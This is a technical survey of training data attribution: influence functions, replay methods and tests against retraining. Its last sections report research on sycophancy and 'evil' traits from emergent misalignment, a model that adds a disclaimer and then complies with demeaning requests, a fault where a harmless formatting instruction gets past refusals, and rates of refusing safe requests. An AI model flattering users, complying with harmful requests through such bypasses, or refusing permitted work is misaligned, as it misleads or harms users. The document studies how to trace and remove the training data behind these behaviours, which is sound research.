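Each backward pass, or replay, gives the effect of every training example on one query. A list of 500 queries needs 500 replays, which take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by measuring combinations of queries. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from the sum of two query gradients returns the sum of the two queries' scores.

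Suppose two training examples have scores of (2, 1) for one query and (1, 2) for another. A replay of the sum of the two queries returns (3, 3). A further forward pass through training gives the dot product of (3, 3) with each query's unknown scores, which is 9 for both. Dividing by 18, the dot product of (3, 3) with itself, shows that the multiple of (3, 3) closest to each query's scores is (1.5, 1.5). One replay therefore recovers what the two queries' scores have in common but not how they differ. A second replay, of a different combination of the queries, would recover both sets of scores exactly.

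Chen and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the whole table of scores with the smallest total squared error, so it concentrates on queries with large scores. SPELL weights every query equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The LDS is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the results of retraining, averaged over queries. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries when 1% of the data is missing.

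| Replays | Method | CIFAR-10 network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | First 50 queries only | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model, which had 92 million parameters, on 2,048 passages from short children's stories. With 100 replays, a fifth as many as MAGIC used, SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's correlation, so someone who needs accurate scores for a few queries would do better to replay those separately. For the CIFAR-10 network, MAGE recovered the table with a relative error of 0.16 after 100 replays, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but MAGE's LDS was lower. The total error can be small even when the estimates are poor for the many queries whose scores are small.

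### The wrong optimizer, large steps and long runs

Most large networks train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and divides the first average by the square root of the second. If removing an example changes a parameter's gradient on the first step from 30 to 27, the formula for plain SGD predicts a smaller step, but AdamW's step stays almost the same because it is about the learning rate in both cases. The removal also changes the running averages, and the SGD formula leaves out their effect on later steps.

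In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive a recursion for AdamW that follows the nudge through the parameters and both averages. They trained four networks with AdamW, removed one example from one step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the change in loss with each method's score. Unlike the tests of MAGIC, this tests the effect of a single point. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each network.

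| Network and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
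| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer improved the scores in every case and nearly doubled the correlation for GPT-2. But with the largest learning rate on digits, even the corrected scores were poor. A larger learning rate moves the parameters farther at each step, so a straight line approximates the change less well, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Scores were much more accurate for examples used near the end of the run, and AdamW-influence ranked the examples within the last few batches almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on digits.

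Lowering the learning rate also changes the network that training produces, so it is not a simple remedy. To identify which scores to distrust, Deng and colleagues estimate each score's error using quantities already available during the original run and one extra Hessian-vector product per step. On the digit networks, the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89.

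### Full runs, short windows and new seeds

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text, and the other half was arithmetic in four formats, which they call families: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and lines of code. The test problems required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in training.

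Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step of the backward pass. That compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$, while 32-bit floating-point arithmetic overflows at around $10^{38}$. About 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass, which made every score finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 removed subsets per seed, neither result was distinguishable from zero.

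Short windows worked far better. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the larger model, trained for another 100 steps, and scored only the data in those steps. They tested four such windows, ranging from before the model could solve any test problem to when it solved most of them. Over 48 random removals of 1% of the data, the median per-query LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. It was lowest in the window where the skill first appeared. Dot products of gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same kind of test.

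The limit on window length is less clear. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 in a window of 400 steps, but the longer windows also used smaller batches, so either change could have caused the drop. The failure on the full run does not contradict Ilyas and Engstrom's results, because they chose smooth training procedures and fine-tuned their language models from pretrained weights.

Even accurate scores were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks of text under another seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was never above 0.09. A block's score in one run was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the block would help in another.

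Patterns across families did carry over. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. Overrepresentation at these extremes therefore shows that the model is sensitive to a family, not that the family helps on balance. To measure net benefit, Lee and colleagues deleted blocks from one family at a time and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds.

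| Deleted blocks | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Lines of code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The four families ranked in the same order as they did in the extremes of the scores. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is suggestive but not strong evidence. Worked examples also share the format of the test problems, so some of their importance may come from teaching the format instead of the arithmetic.

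### When removing a point changes the later data

In online reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly acts, records what happened and updates itself using those records. Removing one record changes the next version of the model, which then acts differently and collects different records. If a record from the first round makes a simulated robot turn left 60% of the time instead of 50%, about 60 of the next 100 records will show left turns, rather than about 50. Replaying the training run without that record, but with the later data fixed, misses this effect.

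In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a second term to the recursion. The first term tracks the nudge's effect through later updates, as in ordinary training. The second measures how the nudge changes the probability of collecting each later record, and how that changes the updates. They tested the scores on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, by removing subsets of records and retraining for two rounds, collecting new data in the second round.

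| Method | Ant, LDS | HalfCheetah, LDS |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Updates and later data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the nudge through later updates improved the correlations, but at about 0.2 they are still low. Including the later data made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues also prove that, with small and falling learning rates, the second term's contribution grows slowly relative to the first's. But the experiment had only two rounds, and the data could change in only one of them, so it is weak evidence about the hundreds of rounds in a typical run.

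A record's measured effect can change sign depending on how many rounds of training are considered. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found records that seemed harmful over a short horizon but were beneficial over more rounds. One of them had helped to stabilise the lander. Scores based only on the current round also tended to overrate records from late in an attempt.

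## Reading influential examples as an explanation

An influence score estimates how removing a training example would change a model's output. A reader shown a list of influential examples may instead take it to mean that the examples resemble the query or contain the answer. People tend to judge the list by resemblance and content because only those are visible in the text.

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The training sentence "The capital of Norway is Oslo" resembles the query but doesn't contain the answer. "Poland's parliament meets in Warsaw, the capital" contains the answer, but if thousands of other documents do too, removing this one would change almost nothing. The dateline "Warsaw, 3 May" states no fact about Poland, yet it may make the model slightly more likely to write "Warsaw".

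Koh and Liang described influence functions as a way to find the training points "most responsible" for a prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, presented these points as explanations of a language model's decisions. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 10,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For a test pair about a manager and a secretary, none of the four most influential training pairs mentioned either role, but in each pair the second sentence mostly repeated words from the first. This suggests that the model relied on shared words.

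Han and colleagues also removed the top-scoring 10% of training examples and retrained the model. Its confidence in its predictions fell by 11.6% on average, but hardly changed when they removed a random 10% instead. This is good evidence that the 1,000 top-scoring examples mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that any of the four examples a reader sees mattered individually.

Some recent papers specify whether they estimate the effect of removing training examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to an output's, and states that it does not estimate the effect of removing them. *Small edits, large models* (2026) scores the same 72 documents with TrackStar, which it treats as a measure of relevance, and with MAGIC, which it uses to estimate the effect of removal.

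### What the lists showed in 2023

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For the queries they tested on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which the number of sequences scoring above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. For one query $\alpha$ was 2.28, so doubling the threshold $x$ left about a fifth as many sequences.

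Influence was therefore concentrated, but in far more than ten examples, since the top 1% of a 5-million-sequence scan is 50,000 sequences. The individual scores were also small. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Raising a completion's probability from one in a million to nearly one requires a total score of about 14, or 140 sequences scoring 0.1 each. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work, concludes that the models did not appear to be reciting individual training examples.

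Famous quotations were an exception, since the top 100 sequences for them all contained nearly identical text. Even so, the top sequence for the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, which contained the whole answer, scored only 0.009, an estimated rise of less than 1% in the completion's probability. The model has probably seen the line so often that another copy makes little difference.

As the models grew, the influential sequences were related to the queries more abstractly. One query was a word problem about a girl selling clips. For the smallest model, an influential sequence came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator. For the largest, one was a worked calculation of an average number of friends. Grosse and colleagues also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the English sequences that had influenced the originals influenced the translations.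 They had almost no influence in the smallest model, and more in each larger one. For simple factual queries, however, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

The published examples were not always the highest-scoring ones. Grosse and colleagues usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. If $a$ is the list of token scores, their measure was

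$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|},$$

which is 1 when one token has all the influence and 0.1 when 100 tokens share it equally. They marked sequences above 2/3 as spurious, but did not know whether such scores were errors or real influence. Many of the completions also came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. The lists therefore suggest which texts made such a response possible, not why the assistant gave it.

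The influence scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues made up a claim that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, then scored different training sentences about him. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the description. Putting the name first greatly reduced the score, to about what it was with the description deleted. Similarly, a passage in which each English sentence was followed by its Chinese translation scored 0.116 for a translation query. With each pair reversed, it scored 0.030, little more than the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

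The reversed texts have the same content but a much lower estimated effect. Influence functions describe only small changes near the final weights, so a full training run might still generalise across word orders.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers. For two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries per model. They then looked for each answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents.

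| Model | Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, Ruis and colleagues found some of the missing answers, those to individual steps, in documents outside the top 500. Documents that demonstrated a method did rank highly. For questions about the slope between two points, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 queries for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one.

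A document's score for one reasoning query also tended to predict its score for another query of the same kind with different numbers. The documents therefore seem to have contributed a procedure. Similar wording could produce the same pattern, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with queries that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, though some of the original correlation seemed to come from the formatting of the steps.

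The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so if the model had learned an answer from a few rare documents, the sample could easily have missed them all. Ruis and colleagues think the model is unlikely to have learned such simple arithmetic this way, and the relevant documents they did find support their view. But their lists can't rule it out for any particular question.

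### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the model

Chang and colleagues measured content and effect separately. They took 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and searched the training text for sources of each one. They compared TrackStar with two methods that don't use the model. BM25, a standard keyword search, ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares numerical summaries of what two texts mean.

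To measure content, they checked whether any of the top ten results stated the fact. To measure effect, they took the finished 8-billion-parameter model, trained it for one more step on a single result, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten results.

| Text searched | Method | Facts stated in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
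|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| | Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% |
| | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| 365 million training passages | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| | Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, but much worse at finding text that changed the model. A sentence can state a fact without changing the model much. Wikipedia sentences already known to state the facts raised the probability by only 0.52%, less than TrackStar's selections did.

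Many of TrackStar's results seem to have helped the model guess. For example, the model could guess where the Ethiopian runner Alemayehu Shumye died from passages about other people called Alemayehu, since the name suggests Ethiopia and therefore Addis Ababa. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which was the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded.

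The extra training step measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which can differ from the effect of leaving it out of training altogether. If the model learned a fact from a passage early on, an extra step on that passage may have little effect. TrackStar has the same limitation because it also uses gradients from the finished model, so its advantage in the last column doesn't show that it would better predict the results of retraining.

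Experiments that remove text from training also distinguish what a text says from how it affects the model. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested facts that language models learned between two checkpoints. Removing every passage that contained both names in a fact reduced learning, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would be from always guessing the most common answer. Removing all mentions of the names stopped the learning completely. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) likewise found that a model trained without the sentences that paired subject and object could still complete many facts in Persian. A model may therefore still give an answer after every document that states it is removed from the training data.

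Open-ended prompts often have no single fact to look for. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) used BM25 and EK-FAC to rank 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts. For OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average, compared with 0.1% for unrelated lists. Agreement ranged from nearly complete for some prompts to none for others.

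Anders and colleagues suggest shortlisting documents by keyword search, then reordering them by influence score. This saves a lot of computation, but a shortlist of 1,000 documents would have missed 72% of the 100 most influential ones. The method would suit a search for relevant text better than a search for everything that affected the model.

### Withholding the evidence and retraining

A more direct test is to show first that a model learned something from a known set of sentences, then check whether influence scores identify those sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with grammatical patterns and facts. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained a second model of each kind without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact.

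They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. For words that usually need a negation, such as "anymore" and "ever", removing the evidence lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were much harder to remove. In a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and just 261 facts passed the test.

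The researchers then scored about 5 million sentences for each pattern or fact, using plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. Each test case had a correct sentence and an incorrect one that differed only in the relevant detail. They subtracted a training sentence's score for the incorrect version from its score for the correct one, to cancel out influence common to both. The table shows the highest share of withheld sentences that any of the three methods placed in the top ten, for models trained on the largest corpora. For facts, only sentences containing both names counted.

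| Withheld evidence | Correct version | Incorrect version | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 30% |
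| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France | Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France | Paris is in Germany | 26% |

Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best for all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar was best for facts. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, because matching the word "himself" was enough. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the rest. It did poorly on facts partly because the subtraction cancels the words the two versions share and leaves only "France" against "Germany". It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

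Users normally see that simpler ranking, because there is rarely a matching incorrect sentence outside such tests. The ranking gave much the same influence results as the subtraction for quantifiers, questions and facts, but it did not reliably find the withheld evidence for reflexives and words that need a negation.

Most of the other sentences in the top ten for grammar were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained both names from the fact, and 66% contained just one, such as Paris without France. Other sentences expressed the same relation for something else, such as the capital of another country.

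The indirect examples for grammar may have helped in combination with the withheld evidence, but they were not sufficient on their own. The second model trained on a corpus that still contained such sentences, and it got the test cases wrong. The experiment shows less about sentences with only one of a fact's two names. Sindlinger and colleagues also withheld those sentences if the name had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus, so some of them may have helped teach the fact. Sentences with only a negation or only one name are also common in any large corpus, so finding them in a top ten means little unless they are more frequent there than elsewhere.

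The experiment may understate how accurate the scores are, because it showed that the withheld sentences mattered as a group, not that each one did. If the model could learn the same pattern from hundreds of sentences, removing one might have no effect, and a low score for it would be correct. A precision of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the scores were wrong.

These results also call for caution because Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and one model architecture, and searched only part of the corpus. Their filters also missed some examples of each pattern, which may explain why the second model still did well on quantifiers after "there". Larger models may draw on different evidence.

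### When the method hides the evidence

Attribution methods sometimes miss supporting documents because of how they compute scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from the supplied documents. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the supporting documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. With 50 per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

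Redundancy may justify some of these low scores, but Yu and colleagues also found that the usual loss hides important tokens. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a training token, and the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss. When the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the crucial token with probability 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that token's contribution to 1% of what it would be with the loss on the right. Less predictable words elsewhere in the document then dominate the score.

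Using the loss on the right restored the contribution of confident tokens. Yu and colleagues also averaged only each document's ten highest token scores, so that irrelevant text could not obscure them. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus others that imitated the query's format, plain gradient dot products recovered 1% of the supporting documents. Either change alone raised this to 30–35%, and both together raised it to 100%. The new loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on an existing set of facts, so its benefit extended beyond finding matching content.

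A document's length matters too. Suppose each token contributes a gradient with a norm of about 1, mostly in a direction unrelated to the query and to the other tokens. The table compares a long passage whose tokens are all very slightly relevant with a sentence and a fragment that each have one highly relevant token.

| Training text | Dot product with the query | Length of its gradient | Score after normalisation |
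|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling passage, 400 tokens | 4 | 20.4 | 0.20 |
| Sentence stating the answer, 16 tokens | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fragment naming the answer, 4 tokens | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Normalisation moves the long passage from first place to last. In Chang and colleagues' search of the training corpus, scaling every gradient to length 1 raised the share of facts stated in the top ten results from 1.5% to 39.3%. Without this scaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages.

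Normalising influence scores can push fragments above sentences that state the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ten examples for facts in their Wikipedia model were phrases without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Normalised scores don't estimate the effect of removing an example, so a fragment at the top of the list may have affected the model less than a passage far below it.

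### What a top-ten list can support

The table sets out some conclusions a reader might draw from a list and the evidence each would need.

| Conclusion | Is the list enough? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contained the answer | Yes, if a listed document states it | None |
| The training data did not contain the answer | No | A search of the whole corpus, including paraphrases and other languages |
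| The model copied this document | No | Close overlap in wording, and a check for other copies |
| The model learned a general method | It suggests so | The same documents ranking highly for related queries, but not for lookalike queries that don't need the method |
| These ten documents caused the answer | No | Retraining without them, compared with retraining without ten random documents |
| The first document mattered more than the tenth | No | Matched retraining without each one |

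A reader should also know how much of the training data the search covered, whether it normalised the scores, and whether anyone removed odd-looking results. If the top ten changes completely without normalisation, the ranking partly reflects the lengths of the documents' gradients. A keyword search of the same data is an easy further check. If it returns nearly the same ten documents, the influence scores add little information beyond the similarity in wording.

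Researchers can also edit a listed document and score it again, as Grosse and colleagues did with word order. Suppose the top document for the Warsaw query is a news report about Poland's parliament. If deleting the sentence about the capital hardly changes the score, but deleting the dateline removes most of it, the score depended on the name "Warsaw" rather than the fact that Warsaw is the capital. This test takes far less computation than retraining, but it explains only the score and doesn't show whether a model trained without the report would still answer "Warsaw".

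## Using influence scores to find and change training data

People use influence scores mainly to correct wrong labels and to find the data behind unwanted behaviour. The scores are worth acting on if they lead to better changes in the training data than a simpler ranking or a random choice would.

### Finding wrong labels

Suppose someone has labelled a spam email as legitimate. Most similar emails carry the label "spam", so a model is likely to reproduce the wrong label only if it has trained on this very email. Removing the email would therefore greatly raise the model's loss on it. Self-influence estimates this rise. It is the ordinary influence score with the training point as its own query:

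$$s_{ii} = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) gives the same explanation for wrongly paired sentences in translation data: the model has to memorise them because it can't work them out from similar examples.

For linear regression, with half the squared error as the loss, self-influence is $h_i e_i^2$, the leverage times the squared residual. In the five-point regression, this is 0.24 at $x = 1$, 0.20 at $x = 4$ and 0.15 at $x = 10$. Removing each of these points and refitting raises the loss on that point by 0.51, 0.28 and 12.42, respectively. Self-influence ranks the most suspicious point, $x = 10$, third because the derivative again leaves out the curvature that the point adds to the total loss.

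Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 emails after flipping the labels of a random 10%. They fitted a logistic regression to the words in the emails, then simulated a person checking the emails and correcting any flipped labels. They compared checking in order of self-influence with checking the highest training loss first and checking at random. Over 40 repetitions, checking by self-influence found the flipped labels and restored the model's accuracy with fewer checks than either alternative.

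Loss is still a strong competitor, because it needs no gradients or Hessian. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) includes it as a "simple but effective baseline" for finding flipped labels. However, a large model may have memorised a wrong label, which makes the training loss on that example low. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) avoids this by measuring the loss on examples the model has not trained on. An example's loss under a model fitted without it equals its training loss plus the leave-one-out effect on that loss, so ranking examples by this held-out loss includes the quantity that self-influence estimates. Cross-validation with five or ten folds approximates the held-out loss for every example in a dataset.

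Results for neural networks are mixed. On a subset of the CIFAR-10 photographs, *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) found that standard influence functions required checking 75% of the training data to find 80% of the wrong labels, which is hardly better than checking at random. The paper attributes this to self-influence there mostly measuring the size of each example's gradient. But on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions came within 4% of the best method. *Integrated Influence* (2025) found that several attribution methods performed about equally well on digits and photographs.

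Most of these tests use randomly flipped labels, which are probably easier to find than real errors. If a faulty rule has labelled every airline newsletter as spam, the model can learn each wrong label from the other newsletters, so each one has low self-influence. The benchmark in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes both random errors and realistic ones from imperfect labelling rules.

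Rare but correct examples can also have high self-influence, like many of the images that Feldman and Zhang found networks had memorised. A low score doesn't guarantee that an example is useful either, since some low-scoring examples in the translation data were just very short segments. A person should therefore check the highest-scoring examples and correct any wrong labels, instead of deleting everything above a threshold.

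### Tracing a behaviour instead of one answer

A model can make mistakes even when every training label is correct. Koh and Liang created such a case using a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital, based on about 20,000 patient records. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, and three of the four who remained had returned to hospital. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. When Koh and Liang scored the training data for its influence on one of these errors, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The cause was harder to find from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

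One query was enough there because all the affected patients shared a recorded feature. Flattery in a language model has no fixed wording, so scores for a single flattering answer may pick out training text that merely shares its topic. *Concept Influence*, by researchers mainly from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, addresses this by changing the measurement. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ along which the activations move when the model shows a certain trait. If $a(x)$ is the activations on a test text $x$, then $v^\top a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present, and the score of training example $i$ is

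$$s_i = \nabla\big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

A negative score means that removing the example should weaken the trait.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure computer code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless. Training on narrow bad data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another language model rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). The researchers then removed the examples that scored as most or least responsible for a trait and retrained the models.

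For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence separated harmful examples from harmless ones better than standard influence functions did on all four datasets. Training on a small, highly ranked subset of the data could produce a worse model than training on all of it. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset scored about 1, while the one trained on the subset scored about 10.

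Two simpler methods don't use gradients. Vector Filter measures how strongly the training example activates the direction, $v^\top a(x_i)$. Projection Difference subtracts from this the value for the answer the model would have given anyway, so it measures what the training answer would add. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
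|---|---|---|
| Standard influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 |

The speedup of over 20 times applies only to Vector Filter. The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating the inverse Hessian, so the full difference is larger.

The simpler methods were competitive when the training data resembled the unwanted behaviour, and for sycophancy Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. They did worse on faulty arithmetic, where Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. The derivation suggests this is because both methods replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how a parameter change from one text carries over to another. A wrong sum may hardly activate an "evil" direction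 even if training on many wrong sums eventually strengthens it.

The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning another model, Qwen2-7B, on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may come partly from using less data, because the score rose with the amount of training data. Comparing this model with one trained on a random 5% would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of using less data.

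### One example behind many answers

Gradient-based influence methods can find training examples that a similarity search misses. *LoRIF* describes an audit of the fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B. The researchers looked for examples that two influence methods independently ranked first for many queries, but that a search for similar internal representations did not return. In one, a user asked for demeaning content under a fictional pretext, and the assistant recognised the problem, added a disclaimer and then complied.

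The queries concerned other sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case about consumer protection, and none resembled the training example. The paper plausibly suggests that the model may have learned a general pattern of complying with requests while adding a disclaimer. A developer could look for other replies of this kind in the training data and rewrite them.

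The audit does not show that this would work, because the researchers did not retrain the model without the example. They also found the example by searching for ones that repeatedly ranked first, and an example with an unusually large gradient can rank first for many queries. The reported queries all concern sensitive subjects, which is some evidence against this explanation. A direct test would be to rewrite all the replies that follow the pattern, retrain, and see whether the answers to such queries change.

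### Chosen data against random data

Testing whether the choice of examples matters requires comparing it with a random choice of the same size. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on all of them produced a model that gave harmful answers about 45% of the time on 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. They scored each example with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the data, and trained 12 models for each condition.

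Removing a random fifth hardly changed the rate. Removing the fifth with the most influence on harmful answers lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least raised it to almost 55%. The scores were therefore informative, but removal had a modest effect because the remaining four-fifths was also bad advice.

Selecting data to train on had a larger effect. Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained separate models on each. Training on the most influential tenth raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points compared with training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order.

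Training loss works well for finding wrong labels, but it predicted little here, and example length did no better. Part of the difference between the groups may come from how well the models learned the task itself, since training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

A random control can also show that a change to the data works for reasons unrelated to the ranking. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B, which complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The fault appeared after training on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In some pairs, the harmful answer was preferred and the refusal was rejected. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers'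 activations matched the direction of the fault. They then either removed 30,000 pairs or swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and retrained the model.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers | Maths problems solved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.67% | 72.0% | 8.8% |
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 2.86% | 72.9% | 9.2% |
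| Swap random pairs | 4.96% | 68.5% | 10.8% |
| Swap top-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 68.2% | 11.2% |

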